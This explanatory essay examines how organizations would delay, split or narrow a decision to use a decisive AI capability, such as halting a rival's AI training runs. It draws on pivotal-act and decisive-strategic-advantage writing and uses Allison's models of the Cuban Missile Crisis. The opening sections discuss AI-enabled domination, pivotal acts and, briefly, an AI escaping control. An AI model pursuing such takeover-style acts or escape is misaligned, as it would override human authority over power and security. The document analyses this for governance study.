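# How organizations would delay, divide or narrow a decision to use a decisive AI capability

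## What is a decisive AI-enabled act, and how can a decision about it fail?

A decisive AI-enabled act is a deliberate, hard-to-reverse use of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability that would change the balance of power or end a rival's effort to build AI. One example would be a government using an AI system to shut down another country's AI development. Writers on AI strategy have argued for more than a decade about whether such an act will become possible and whether anyone should want it. They have written far less about how the company or government that held the capability would decide whether to use it.

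Political scientists and psychologists have long studied how organizations make grave decisions, mostly by looking at wars and foreign-policy crises. The political scientist Graham Allison explained government conduct with three models, two of which drop the assumption that a government decides like a single person. Veto-player theory is about the people who must agree before a change can happen, and groupthink research is about close-knit groups that agree before they have weighed the alternatives. As far as the public record shows, no government or company has carried out a decisive AI-enabled act, so all the evidence about how one would decide comes from analogy with other kinds of decisions.

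### Advantage and act

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, quotes his definition, under which an actor has such an advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, as having an effective counter to every move an actor's opponents could make. A state might meet this narrower definition without ruling any other state.

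On either definition, a state can hold the advantage without using it. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over whether the United States did this in the first years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, any small group within it would have found it hard. These are conjectures from a discussion thread, but Grace distinguishes what a state could do from what its officials could get it to do.

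The other source term is "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the entry, by late 2021 researchers used the term for good events that overturn the current situation, either by winning outright or by greatly raising the odds of winning. An AI preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, even temporarily, would count, but curing cancer would not.

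Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the term more narrowly in *AGI Ruin*. He defines a pivotal act as one large task done with an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) that stops other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. He argues that one is needed because time is limited. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, he supposes, five other actors will be able to as well, and some of them will be careless. He also writes that all known pivotal acts are outside the range of policies the public would consider, and that he expects them to stay there. If he is right, no ordinary policy process would have prepared an official to approve such a proposal.

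A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term "pivotal act", arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones, though heroic changes seldom make complex systems safer. The objection to the line has some force. Whether a rival's program has ended or only lost three months is a matter of degree, and the people deciding would probably disagree about which had happened.

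The term "decisive AI-enabled act" keeps Yudkowsky's idea of a single deed and Bostrom's idea of a shift of power. The act need not bring world domination, since ending one rival's program is enough. It also need not turn out well, because people deciding whether to act do not yet know the outcome. It must be deliberate, which excludes an AI system escaping control and doing great damage, since nobody decided on that.

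Writers disagree about whether anyone could ever be in a position to commit such an act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage". Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. It would also depend on the technology not spreading gradually through many economies, as industrial machinery did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a large enough lead is less likely than proponents of racing believe, partly because AI may improve in steps too small for any one of them to be decisive. Mateusz adds that much stronger countries have often failed to impose a government on weaker ones, and cites the American wars in Vietnam,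 Afghanistan and Iraq.

These doubts are strong for complete domination but weaker for a narrower act against one rival's AI program, though a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. People with authority could also face a decision to use a decisive capability if they mistakenly believe they have one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes any strategy of seeking a decisive advantage, but acknowledges that some key decision makers take such a strategy seriously.

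### An invented case

Suppose a company trains a new AI model and concludes that it is 180 days ahead of a rival state. The company tells its government that the model could halt the rival's largest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. This example leaves out how the model would do so, because the method does not affect who decides.

Eight parties must agree or cooperate before anything happens. Three are inside the company. The chief executive has to offer the model, the board has to let the offer stand, and the security staff control who can run it. The other five belong to the government:

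- the defense department, which would carry out the operation
- an intelligence agency, which would estimate how far the rival has got and how it would respond
- the treasury, which would have to prepare for economic retaliation
- the diplomats, who would face the allies and the rival afterwards
- the president, who would give the order.

"Agree or cooperate" covers two kinds of power. The president can refuse outright. The security staff may have no formal right to refuse, but they can delay everything by taking three weeks over a transfer the chief executive wanted done in two days.

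### Decision latency and the lead

Decision latency is the time from when an organization knows it could act to when it acts or finally declines. This report divides it into five stages, a working division and not an established scheme. In the *report* stage, the people who discovered the capability tell people who can act on the news. In *assessment*, others check whether the claim is true and what would follow from acting on it. Staff then draw up *options*, which should include waiting and doing nothing. In *approval*, whoever has the authority chooses among them, and *execution* runs from the order to the act. Real decisions also return to earlier stages, as when a lawyer or a general raises a question about an attractive option and everyone has to go back to assessment.

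How long is too long? The number of days means nothing until one compares it with the lead, the time a rival would need to reach the same capability. A latency of 60 days uses up a third of a 180-day lead and the whole of a 60-day one. In the simplest form, an organization can still act while it alone has the capability only if

report + assessment + options + approval + execution < lead,

where each term is the time that the stage adds to the total.

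A single stage of a decision can use up an organization's lead over a rival. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) imagines a team that needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling an AI that otherwise works. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful developer. Six months is about 180 days, so in the invented case a cautious assessment could by itself take as long as the rival needs to catch up, before anyone had written an options paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

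Officials would also have to estimate the lead, because it depends on what a secretive rival is doing, and the eight parties might well believe in different deadlines. Theft could shorten the lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that competitors can catch up if well-resourced states can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and that the major laboratories will probably not soon be secure enough to rule this out. If a rival stole the model on day 40 of the invented case, the government's remaining lead would fall from 140 days to however long the rival needed to get the model working, and the government might not know about the theft.

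### Thirteen days in October 1962

Scholars of government decisions have studied the Cuban Missile Crisis more thoroughly than any other case, and its timeline shows how a decision moves through the stages.

The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* gives the sequence of events in the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and on the morning of 16 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President John F. Kennedy. Kennedy's advisers met before noon, and for two days they mainly discussed military action. On 18 October they began to explore a naval blockade, and on 19 October two working groups wrote up the blockade and the military option for the president. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October, announced it to the nation as a "quarantine" on 22 October, and put it into effect on 24 October,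 when Soviet ships began to turn back. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a letter hinting at a settlement in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and the same day an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, killing its pilot. Kennedy replied to the first letter and offered the promise not to invade, while his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to dismantle his missiles.

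The advisers are known as ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, named himself chairman and listed twelve other regular members by office. Their holders were:

- Vice President Lyndon Johnson
- Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his under secretary, George Ball
- Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric
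- Secretary of the Treasury Douglas Dillon
- Attorney General Robert Kennedy
- Director of Central Intelligence John McCone
- General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador-at-large and a former ambassador in Moscow
- Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel
- McGeorge Bundy

The memorandum is dated 22 October, so Kennedy founded the committee two days after he had chosen the blockade. The list is therefore an imperfect guide to who influenced the choice. Former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, for example, argued his view on 17 October but was not a member of the committee.

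Of the five stages, the report took two days, from the photographs to the president's briefing. Assessment and options ran together for a little over four days, until the approval on 20 October, and execution took four more. On 17 October McNamara and Taylor argued against warning the Soviets first, because a warning would give the missiles time to become operational. Their argument was about latency and a closing window. A day later the Central Intelligence Agency reported that the medium-range missiles were already operational. The chance to strike before any missile was ready had apparently gone by the third day of talks, but the advisers deliberated for two more days.

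Kennedy's government may have been lucky to take more than a day to decide. On the first day Kennedy stressed that the missiles had to be taken out, and by the State Department's account the military option was still ahead on the evening of 17 October. A government that had decided in one day would probably have chosen an attack. So latency alone is not evidence of good or bad judgment.

The crisis has limits as an analogy for AI. Kennedy's government owned the ships and planes it was arguing about, whereas a private company holds the model in the invented case. Kennedy was also responding to a rival's move, while the government in the invented case would be deciding whether to move first, and nothing would force it to decide at all.

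### Stall, split and capture

A decision can fail because the policy is bad or, whatever the merits of the act, because the organization handles the decision badly.

A *stall* occurs when an organization fails to decide before the chance to act has passed. In the invented case, the treasury is still asking for changes to the options paper on day 180, when the rival's own model reaches the same capability. If the president instead hears the arguments and refuses on day 50, the process has worked, even if historians later think the answer was wrong.

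A *split* occurs when parts of the organization pursue different or contradictory courses. For example, the defense department might ready the model for use while diplomats assure a rival that nobody intends to use it. The rival then has to guess which to believe, and may act on the more frightening possibility.

*Capture* means that a few people make the decision without others who would normally take part. The chief executive and two presidential aides might settle the matter over a weekend and tell the board, the diplomats and the treasury on Monday. Such a decision is fast, and it can be legal, because the law may allow the president to order the act without requiring consultation.

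A stall could well lead to capture, because people who believe the full group will never agree in time have a reason to stop asking it. A commenter on *Unilateral pivotal acts, and government-backed governance efforts to slow down AI capabilities* finds it hard to imagine consensus on an act of this kind within a single capable US agency, much less across the government, and therefore regards every such act as unilateral. This is one person's impression, and the commenter doesn't consider the possibility that nothing happens.

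Capture is also risky for those who attempt it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. He writes that a chief executive who hired such people would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

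## How do an organization's routines delay a decision?

An organization can lose weeks on a decision that nobody opposes, because its staff handle new problems with procedures they built for old ones. Much of political scientists' understanding of this comes from Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which he expanded into the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. Allison explains the American blockade of Cuba in three ways, each assuming something different about what a government is.

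### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison pictures someone watching chess on a screen that shows the moves but not the players. At first, the viewer would assume that one person is moving the pieces to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. The players could also be several people with different aims who share control of the pieces and bargain over the moves.

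The single player corresponds to the rational-actor model, or Model I, which Allison considered the standard way of thinking about foreign policy. It treats a government as one person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. The government picks the option that best serves its goals, so a scholar explains an act by finding the goal that made it sensible. In this account, Kennedy's government compared six responses, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and chose the blockade because it showed resolve but left the Soviet Union room to retreat without humiliation.

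The organizational process model (Model II) explains the same blockade as the output of organizations following their routines, while the bureaucratic politics model (Model III) explains it as the result of bargaining among officials. Allison tried both on a case that ought to favor Model I, since a small group deciding under the threat of nuclear war is about as close as a government comes to having a single decision-maker. He described the three accounts as exercises in generating hypotheses, not testing them.

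### How Model II works

In Model II, a government is a collection of "semi-feudal, loosely allied organizations" headed by leaders. No leader can watch everything, so the government divides its problems among these organizations and gives each one power over its share. Each then decides much of what it notices, what it reports and how it responds. In the invented case, the intelligence agency would see a question about a rival's computers, while the treasury would see one about trade and debt.

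*Standard operating procedures* are fixed routines for familiar tasks. They let hundreds of ordinary people act together reliably, and Allison grants that on average they work better than handling each case from scratch with the same talent and time. But he argues that critical cases are rarely standard, and that organizations often handle them slowly or badly. In a Soviet example from Heitchue (2022), planners hid the destination of the Cuban operation even from their own troops, some of whom arrived with winter clothing, yet the crews in Cuba made no attempt to hide the missile sites from American spy planes. Heitchue attributes this to standard practice.

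An organization needs a *program*, a cluster of rehearsed procedures, to carry out a complex action. Its *repertoire* is the short list of programs it has ready. Leaders can choose among these programs and combine them, but they cannot change one much at the last minute. Allison's example is Tsar Nicholas II, who in 1914 could order either full mobilization or none because the Russian army had no program for partial mobilization.

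An organization's goals often conflict, and its staff usually handle this by attending to one goal at a time. The unit closest to a problem applies the limits it cares about most, and a different unit applies different limits to the next problem. This *sequential attention to goals* can send a plan back to a unit that has already reviewed it. Lawyers at the defense department might clear an operation, but if the security staff then changed it to protect the model, the lawyers would have to review it again.

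When no routine fits, staff search for an answer, starting near the symptom and then near whatever the organization is already doing. Allison took much of this from the organization theorists Herbert Simon and James March. Simon called the usual stopping rule *satisficing*, which *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) defines as looking through the alternatives until one passes a set threshold. Suppose three plans are worth 4, 6 and 9 points and the threshold is 5. A planner who considers them in that order takes the plan worth 6 and never looks at the one worth 9. Satisficing saves time when an acceptable plan is nearby, and the search becomes slow only when no nearby plan is acceptable.

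Finally, organizations avoid uncertainty. They make stable arrangements with one another, such as agreed shares of the budget, and prepare for a few standard scenarios instead of estimating how likely many futures are. Allison writes that the US Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although supporting ground troops in a limited war was the more likely task.

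Leaders can disturb these routines but can't really control them. President Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed until you were exhausted and finding it just as it was before. Allison expects large changes mainly after disasters, after years of shrinking budgets, or when leaders who want change have extra money to spend. Otherwise, as a rule of thumb, he expects an organization to do tomorrow almost what it does today.

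Two of his propositions apply to a decisive AI-enabled act. The first is that projects that need several organizations to act with great precision and coordination are unlikely to succeed. The second is that when a project requires existing units to do tasks they have no program for, they rarely carry it out as its designers intended.

### The flight that found the missiles

By 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies had several hints of missiles in Cuba. Soviet ships with unusually large hatches had arrived riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky, light cargo. Many refugees had reported seeing missiles, and Fidel Castro's pilot had boasted over drinks that Cuba had atomic weapons. On 12 September a CIA agent had seen the rear of what looked like a long-range missile.

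The officials who concluded on 19 September that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba did not have all of this information. An agent's report normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. Staff in Florida needed two weeks to check a refugee's story against the many false ones. Allison regards the conclusion as reasonable given the information that had arrived by then.

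On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the first successful flight came ten days later. As Allison tells it, the Defense Department argued that an Air Force officer should fly the plane, since the Cubans might shoot it down, while the CIA insisted that intelligence flights were its job. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. Five days passed before a committee approved a flight plan with an Air Force pilot. His engine apparently failed on 9 October. After more argument, the Air Force trained its pilots on the CIA's specially modified planes, and the flight of 14 October photographed the missiles.

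Allison attributes the timing of the discovery of the missiles in Cuba to the intelligence agencies' established routines. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) uses newly declassified documents to show that much of the delay began with a political choice. On 10 September, Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the chairman of the committee on spy flights 30 minutes to say how badly the government needed to fly over Cuba at all. At a meeting that evening, Secretary of State Rusk warned that losing a plane would cause an uproar at home and abroad. The officials replaced the one overflight left for September with four more limited flights, two that would stay over international waters and two that would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Kennedy approved the schedule the next day.

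A routine then made the political choice cause a much longer delay. Because the CIA found it hard to get overflights approved, it saved them for good weather and aborted any mission for which forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud. Four flights now had to wait for clear skies during hurricane season. Recognizable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area by 17 or 18 September, but Washington did not establish that it was there until 15 October, about four weeks later.

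Holland also reports that on 4 October John McCone, the CIA director, told a White House group that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. A State Department official still won agreement for a study of other ways to watch the island, due on 9 October. During the ten days, officials were therefore reconsidering whether to fly while the Air Force and CIA argued about who would fly. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) adds that McCone demanded a return to sweeping overflights but got a curtailed flight over western Cuba.

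Model II explains only part of the gap, because Bundy and Rusk limited the flights on purpose. The weather rule then prolonged the effects of that choice in a way they had not foreseen. The delay also came before decision latency began, because Kennedy could not weigh a response to missiles he did not know about. A company could lose time in the same way by postponing tests of what its new model can do.

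### The "surgical" strike

At first Kennedy and most of his advisers preferred a quick air strike on the missiles alone. They asked the Air Force to work out the details. Its planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, prepared for emergencies such as a Soviet seizure of Berlin. Their new plan covered every missile site, storage depot and airport, and also, in deference to the Navy, the Cuban artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. It called for at least 500 sorties (individual flights by attacking aircraft).

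The advisers repeatedly said they were bewildered by the size of the planned attack. It was so large partly because American manuals listed the missiles as "mobile", so planners assumed that they had to bomb widely in case the missiles had moved. On 21 October, the day after he had chosen the blockade, Kennedy asked again about a small strike. General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the tactical air forces, told him that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness. During the second week, a closer look showed that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. Planners then specified a smaller strike, and the advisers added it to their options.

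Allison goes further than his evidence when he calls Sweeney's figure false. The new classification shows that the Air Force could have planned a smaller attack, but not that pilots would have hit every missile or that analysts had found them all. CIMSEC's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis* says practical doubts probably delayed an order to strike, because nobody could guarantee that every site would be destroyed.

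Allison also gives a second reason for rejecting the strike, unrelated to routines. Several advisers thought a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Allison does not establish how much each reason mattered. He worked from the public record and interviews with participants. Kennedy had secretly taped many of the key meetings, and Tierney later used those tapes to study how the Pearl Harbor comparison affected the discussion.

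His evidence does support a narrower claim. When the leaders asked for a new option, the planners sent back a version of an old one, and the small strike dropped out of consideration for a week without anyone having to refuse the request.

### The Navy and the blockade line

The Navy already had a detailed blockade plan, and the first stage was under way before Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. The next day the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to participants, Kennedy agreed immediately and overrode the Navy's protests.

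Allison doubts that the Navy's ships moved. Their original line was an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. On 26 October a party from an American destroyer boarded a freighter 180 miles northeast of Nassau, which the Navy had trailed since about 10:30 the night before. Allison calculates from the distance and the time that the destroyer must have been waiting on the original arc. He also noticed that a Soviet tanker had reached Havana, and that it was not the one the government named as the first to pass. He suspects that the Navy's resistance forced Kennedy to let one or more ships through.

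He admits that this reconstruction is partly speculative, and it is the weakest of the three episodes. Destroyers leave their stations to follow ships, so one destroyer's position is weak evidence of where the whole line lay. Kennedy may also have deliberately let tankers through to give Khrushchev the time Ormsby-Gore wanted him to have.

The quarrel of 24 October is better evidence about routines, if the journalist Elie Abel, Allison's source, reported it correctly. Secretary of Defense McNamara went to the Navy's command center to ask what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, waved a manual of regulations at him and said it was all in there. The Navy's routines let this operation start almost at once, but they left McNamara unsure what his own ships would do.

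### Can simple routines make an organization clever?

The speed of the blockade counts against the common reading of Model II, in which routines mostly get in the way. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made the fullest case against that reading, in a critique of all three models. They complain that Allison left his assumptions unclear. Model II sometimes describes organizations that share goals but have limited knowledge, and sometimes organizations that compete for influence, which makes it hard to distinguish from Model III. They argue that Model III has so many variables that it explains very little, and that it includes almost nothing about how hierarchy affects bargaining.

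Bendor and Hammond also argue that Allison built Model I so that it would compare badly with his other models. His rational government faces no uncertainty and barely considers how a rival will respond. To show what he left out, they describe a small game about inspecting Cuba. The first number in each pair is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to the Soviet Union.

| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets hold back |
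|---|---|---|
| US inspects closely | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| US inspects casually | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

For any fixed pair of moves, one side would gain by switching. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets should not install missiles, and then the Americans should save the effort of inspecting closely. But if the Americans stop inspecting closely, the Soviets should install the missiles. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random with the right odds. With these payoffs, the United States inspects closely one time in three, and the Soviet Union installs missiles three times in five. The payoffs are made up, but they show that a perfectly rational government would sometimes inspect carelessly and miss something. Thin surveillance in September 1962 therefore does not by itself prove that routines had failed.

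Their main objection to Model II concerns the step from simple rules to simple, predictable behavior. They take a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

x(next) = 3.7 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the values never settle. An observer who saw only the numbers would probably think they were random. Chess has six kinds of piece and a handful of rules for moving them, yet nobody will ever exhaust the possible games, and a navy has far more parts. In an organization with thousands of rules, such as a court system or a tax authority, an outsider may know every rule and still not know which one an official will apply.

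Bendor and Hammond show that Allison's conclusion does not follow from his premises, which undermines his rule that tomorrow will look almost like today. They do not claim that any particular agency follows the formula above.

They then turn to what organizations can do that individuals cannot. A person can attend to one thing at a time, while an organization can give ten parts of a problem to ten people and have them work at once. Specialists make fewer elementary mistakes in their own field. An organization can also be more reliable than any of its parts. In the program to build the Polaris missile, the Navy had several teams develop the same key component independently. If each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is

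1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With three teams and even odds for each, that comes to 87.5 percent. The formula holds only if the teams fail independently, but three teams that share a faulty test could all fail together.

Allison and Simon reached opposite views of routines largely because Allison compared organizations with a perfectly rational person, while Simon compared them with an ordinary person of limited knowledge and attention. Organizations look clumsy next to a perfectly rational person, but an ordinary person could never run a blockade alone. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States would have done in 1962 if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

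That question supports Model II when the task is new, because the organization then has to invent its procedures. Even Bendor and Hammond count Allison's treatment of Model II among the strongest parts of his book. Their criticism does not refute the claim that, on short notice, leaders can mostly choose only among things their organizations already know how to do, and that the people who carry out an order settle many of its details. Organizations can carry out a rehearsed task very quickly. Allison's broader suggestion that routines make organizations slow and predictable does not hold up against the criticism.

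### An act that nobody has rehearsed

Applying Model II to a decisive AI-enabled act takes some inference, because neither Allison's 1969 article nor Bendor and Hammond's criticism of his models deals with AI. Such an act would require several organizations to cooperate closely on something none of them had done before, which combines the two conditions under which Allison expected projects to go wrong. The delay should occur mainly in the assessment and options stages.

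Officials would be slow to assess the company's claim about its model because they would first have to agree on who checks it, what counts as an adequate test, and who may see the results. In 1962 the Air Force and the CIA argued for days over which of them should fly a type of plane that both already operated. Agencies would have more to argue about with a model that none of them had ever run.

The length of this delay depends on how managers divide the work. Suppose that in the invented case the intelligence agency needs 20 days to study the rival, the defense department 30 days to test the operation, and the treasury 40 days to prepare for retaliation. If each waits for the one before, the reviews take 90 days, half of the company's 180-day lead. If all three start together, they take 40 days. The parallel work that Bendor and Hammond describe could therefore save 50 days, provided that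 no review depends on another's results. That may well not be the case, since the treasury can hardly prepare for retaliation before anyone knows what the operation would do.

When asked for options, departments would probably favor plans they already have. The defense department would probably propose an adapted version of an existing cyber operation or air strike, the treasury sanctions, and the diplomats talks. Some of these might be better than using the model. But the president might never be offered a narrow, reversible use of the model, or might be offered it only as part of a much larger attack, as happened with the surgical strike.

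Execution could be faster or slower than leaders intended. Staff might carry out familiar steps, such as moving ships or alerting bases, too quickly, but lose time on unfamiliar steps because they had to invent them as they went.

The lack of a routine could also speed up a decision. Without a rule on who has to review the act, a president in a hurry could skip checks that an ordinary military operation would require. The prediction of delay therefore applies to a government that tries to decide through its normal staff work, and is of little use for one that bypasses that work.

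The clearest evidence against the prediction would be that organizations assessed and planned a new kind of act as quickly as a rehearsed one of similar size and risk. It would also be evidence against the prediction if planners were asked for an option that no organization had on file, produced it promptly and carried it out as designed. Researchers could test the prediction before a real crisis by giving the same unfamiliar problem to two similar groups of officials, only one of which has practiced the procedure, and seeing whether practice saves time.

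A long delay alone would not confirm the prediction, because leaders sometimes wait on purpose, as Bundy and Rusk did when they cut back the flights over Cuba. From outside, a deliberate wait can look just like a slow routine. Investigators would need dated records of who was waiting for whom to tell the two apart, and such records can take decades to become public. Holland's documents on the U-2 were released only some four decades after the crisis.

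## How does bargaining among officials split a decision?

Allison's bureaucratic politics model (Model III) covers how leaders settle disagreements among themselves, whereas Model II is about what organizations can offer those leaders. Allison thinks most of the officials who bargain fight hard because they believe a wrong choice could do irreparable damage, not because they are petty.

### Who plays, and for what

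The players are individuals in particular jobs. The central players are the president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the CIA director, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national security adviser. Their personal staffs rank next, followed by the political appointees and career officials in the departments. Members of Congress, journalists and interest groups join in on some issues. The chief executive in the invented case would probably belong with these outsiders, having great influence over the model but no regular part in the bargaining.

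Officials at different levels want different things from the same issue. A president mostly tries to keep options open until some of the uncertainty clears. A cabinet secretary needs commitments from other secretaries. An official further down has to get the boss's attention, and then make the boss confident enough to act. A president may therefore put off a choice that a deputy is trying to force.

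Allison's best-known proposition is that "where you stand depends on where you sit," a saying he credits to Don K. Price. In his example, a quarrel over the B-36 bomber, no one was surprised when Admiral Radford testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, or when Air Force Secretary Symington said it could destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. A department's staff supply much of what its head reads each day, and they expect their head to defend them. A secretary of state often has to give way to the secretary of defense, even though doing so strains his diplomats' loyalty.

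Office creates only a tendency, because officials also bring "baggage" to the job: temperament, convictions, and debts to groups outside the government.

An official's power depends on bargaining advantages such as legal authority, expertise or a loyal department, on how well the official uses them, and on how strong other players believe them to be. Losing a fight damages an official's reputation, so officials prefer fights they can win. In the invented case, a treasury secretary who thinks the president has already decided might keep quiet about retaliation and save his influence for the budget. The president would then hear less opposition than there was.

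### Channels, deadlines and unintended results

An *action channel* is the regular path by which an issue reaches a decision. It determines who takes part, when they join, what advantages they have, and which department carries out the result. For example, American weapons purchases go through the annual budget, while the White House, the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA debate the response to a crisis. Officials could plausibly treat a decisive AI-enabled act as a covert operation, a military strike or a matter of technology policy. Each label would bring in different people, so officials would have good reason to argue about the label before they argued about the act.

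Deadlines push busy officials to take sides, because those who hesitate miss the chance to take part and those who are unsure lose to more confident colleagues. An official who favors a course by only 51 to 49 therefore argues for it as if the case were clear. This may speed up the decision, but it hides doubts that the president might have wanted to hear.

Sometimes one group wins outright, but Allison thinks that more often groups with different aims produce a result that none of them intended. He compares government action to a collage of individual choices, the results of large and small quarrels, and mistakes. In the invented case, the defense department might win permission to prepare the model, the diplomats might win permission to reassure the rival, and the treasury might win a delay in its own preparations. Each concession is reasonable alone, but together they split the decision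 and leave the government unready for retaliation.

Allison warns that bargaining among officials can lead a government to a disastrous choice. Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack on Pearl Harbor, expected up to a year of victories but had no confidence in winning a war that lasted two or three years, and Japan attacked anyway. The example is consistent with Model III but hardly proves it, since a single ruler can also take a bad gamble.

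### Air strike or blockade

Kennedy had limited his own choices before anyone found the missiles. With congressional elections approaching, Republicans were attacking him for doing nothing about Cuba. In September 1962 he answered by promising to act if the Soviet Union brought in offensive weapons, as distinct from defensive ones. Allison argues that this promise ruled out both inaction and quiet diplomacy for Kennedy, although two of his main advisers first leaned toward one or the other. Kennedy's recording of the evening meeting on 16 October supports this. He remarked that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care, but that doing nothing after saying the opposite would increase the danger.

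The advisers' positions moved a good deal during the week. The table combines Allison's account with the recordings and the surviving minutes.

| Adviser | Office | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of defense | The missiles change little militarily | Blockade |
| Robert Kennedy | Attorney general | Raises the idea of an invasion | Blockade |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Diplomacy, then no action | Air strike |
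| Theodore Sorensen | Special counsel | A strong response, but fears disaster | Blockade |
| Joint Chiefs | Heads of the armed services | Military attack | Military attack |
| Dean Acheson | None (former secretary of state) | Air strike | Air strike |

McNamara first argued that "a missile is a missile" and that it made no great difference whether one from Cuba or one from the Soviet Union killed you. When he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response, he and his deputy turned to the blockade as a fallback. Allison considers this shift crucial because McNamara ran the department that would carry out any attack and had the president's full confidence.

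Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, passing a note that said he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt while planning Pearl Harbor. Once his own brother had made that comparison, the president could not order such an attack without seeming to accept the comparison. On 17 October the president flew to Connecticut to campaign so that the Soviets would not suspect anything, and his brother informally led the group. By that evening, in Allison's account, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen had formed a coalition behind the blockade.

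Supporters of an air strike included the Joint Chiefs, McCone, Rusk and Acheson. Allison suggests that Kennedy was less comfortable with these people, and that their support for the strike made him hesitate. Sorensen also gave him a memorandum saying that the strike could not be limited to the missiles. This was the Air Force's estimate, and nobody had examined it closely. Allison thinks Kennedy might have chosen the strike if any one of these factors had been missing. That is a guess, since nobody can test what would have happened without Robert Kennedy.

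The recordings correct parts of this story. Allison writes that Robert Kennedy looked from the start for a way to avoid the air strike, but on the first evening Robert Kennedy was asking about an invasion and wondering aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for one. Allison may also have dated the coalition a day too early. The president said in a note he dictated for himself late on 18 October that opinion had shifted that day from a strike to a blockade, which fits the State Department's timeline.

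Bundy is the hardest to classify. According to Kennedy's note, he opposed any action because the Soviets might respond against Berlin, but the next morning he told the other advisers that he favored an air strike. He later said that Kennedy had asked him to keep that option alive. If so, he didn't switch because of his office or his convictions, and anyone reading only the minutes would misjudge him.

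The recordings show Kennedy taking an active part and questioning both sides. On 19 October he defended a limited response before the Joint Chiefs, one of whom compared the blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. On 27 October he kept pressing for a settlement that most of his advisers disliked. It included a trade of the missiles in Turkey, which he partly concealed from them. The recordings are better evidence about Kennedy than about how the coalition formed, because the microphones were in the Oval Office and the Cabinet Room and the advisers did much of their bargaining at the State Department.

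### A president among the players

Soon after *Essence of Decision* appeared, Krasner (1972) objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that it is misleading to treat Kennedy as one player among many if he could reject what most of his advisers wanted. A president appoints the other main players, influences their budgets and can dismiss those who keep disagreeing. The most important action channel is access to the president, and the president largely decides who has it. Robert Kennedy took part in the crisis because his brother relied on him, not because his office entitled him to. In 1973 the political scientist Robert Art also emphasized that presidents choose their advisers and can overrule them.

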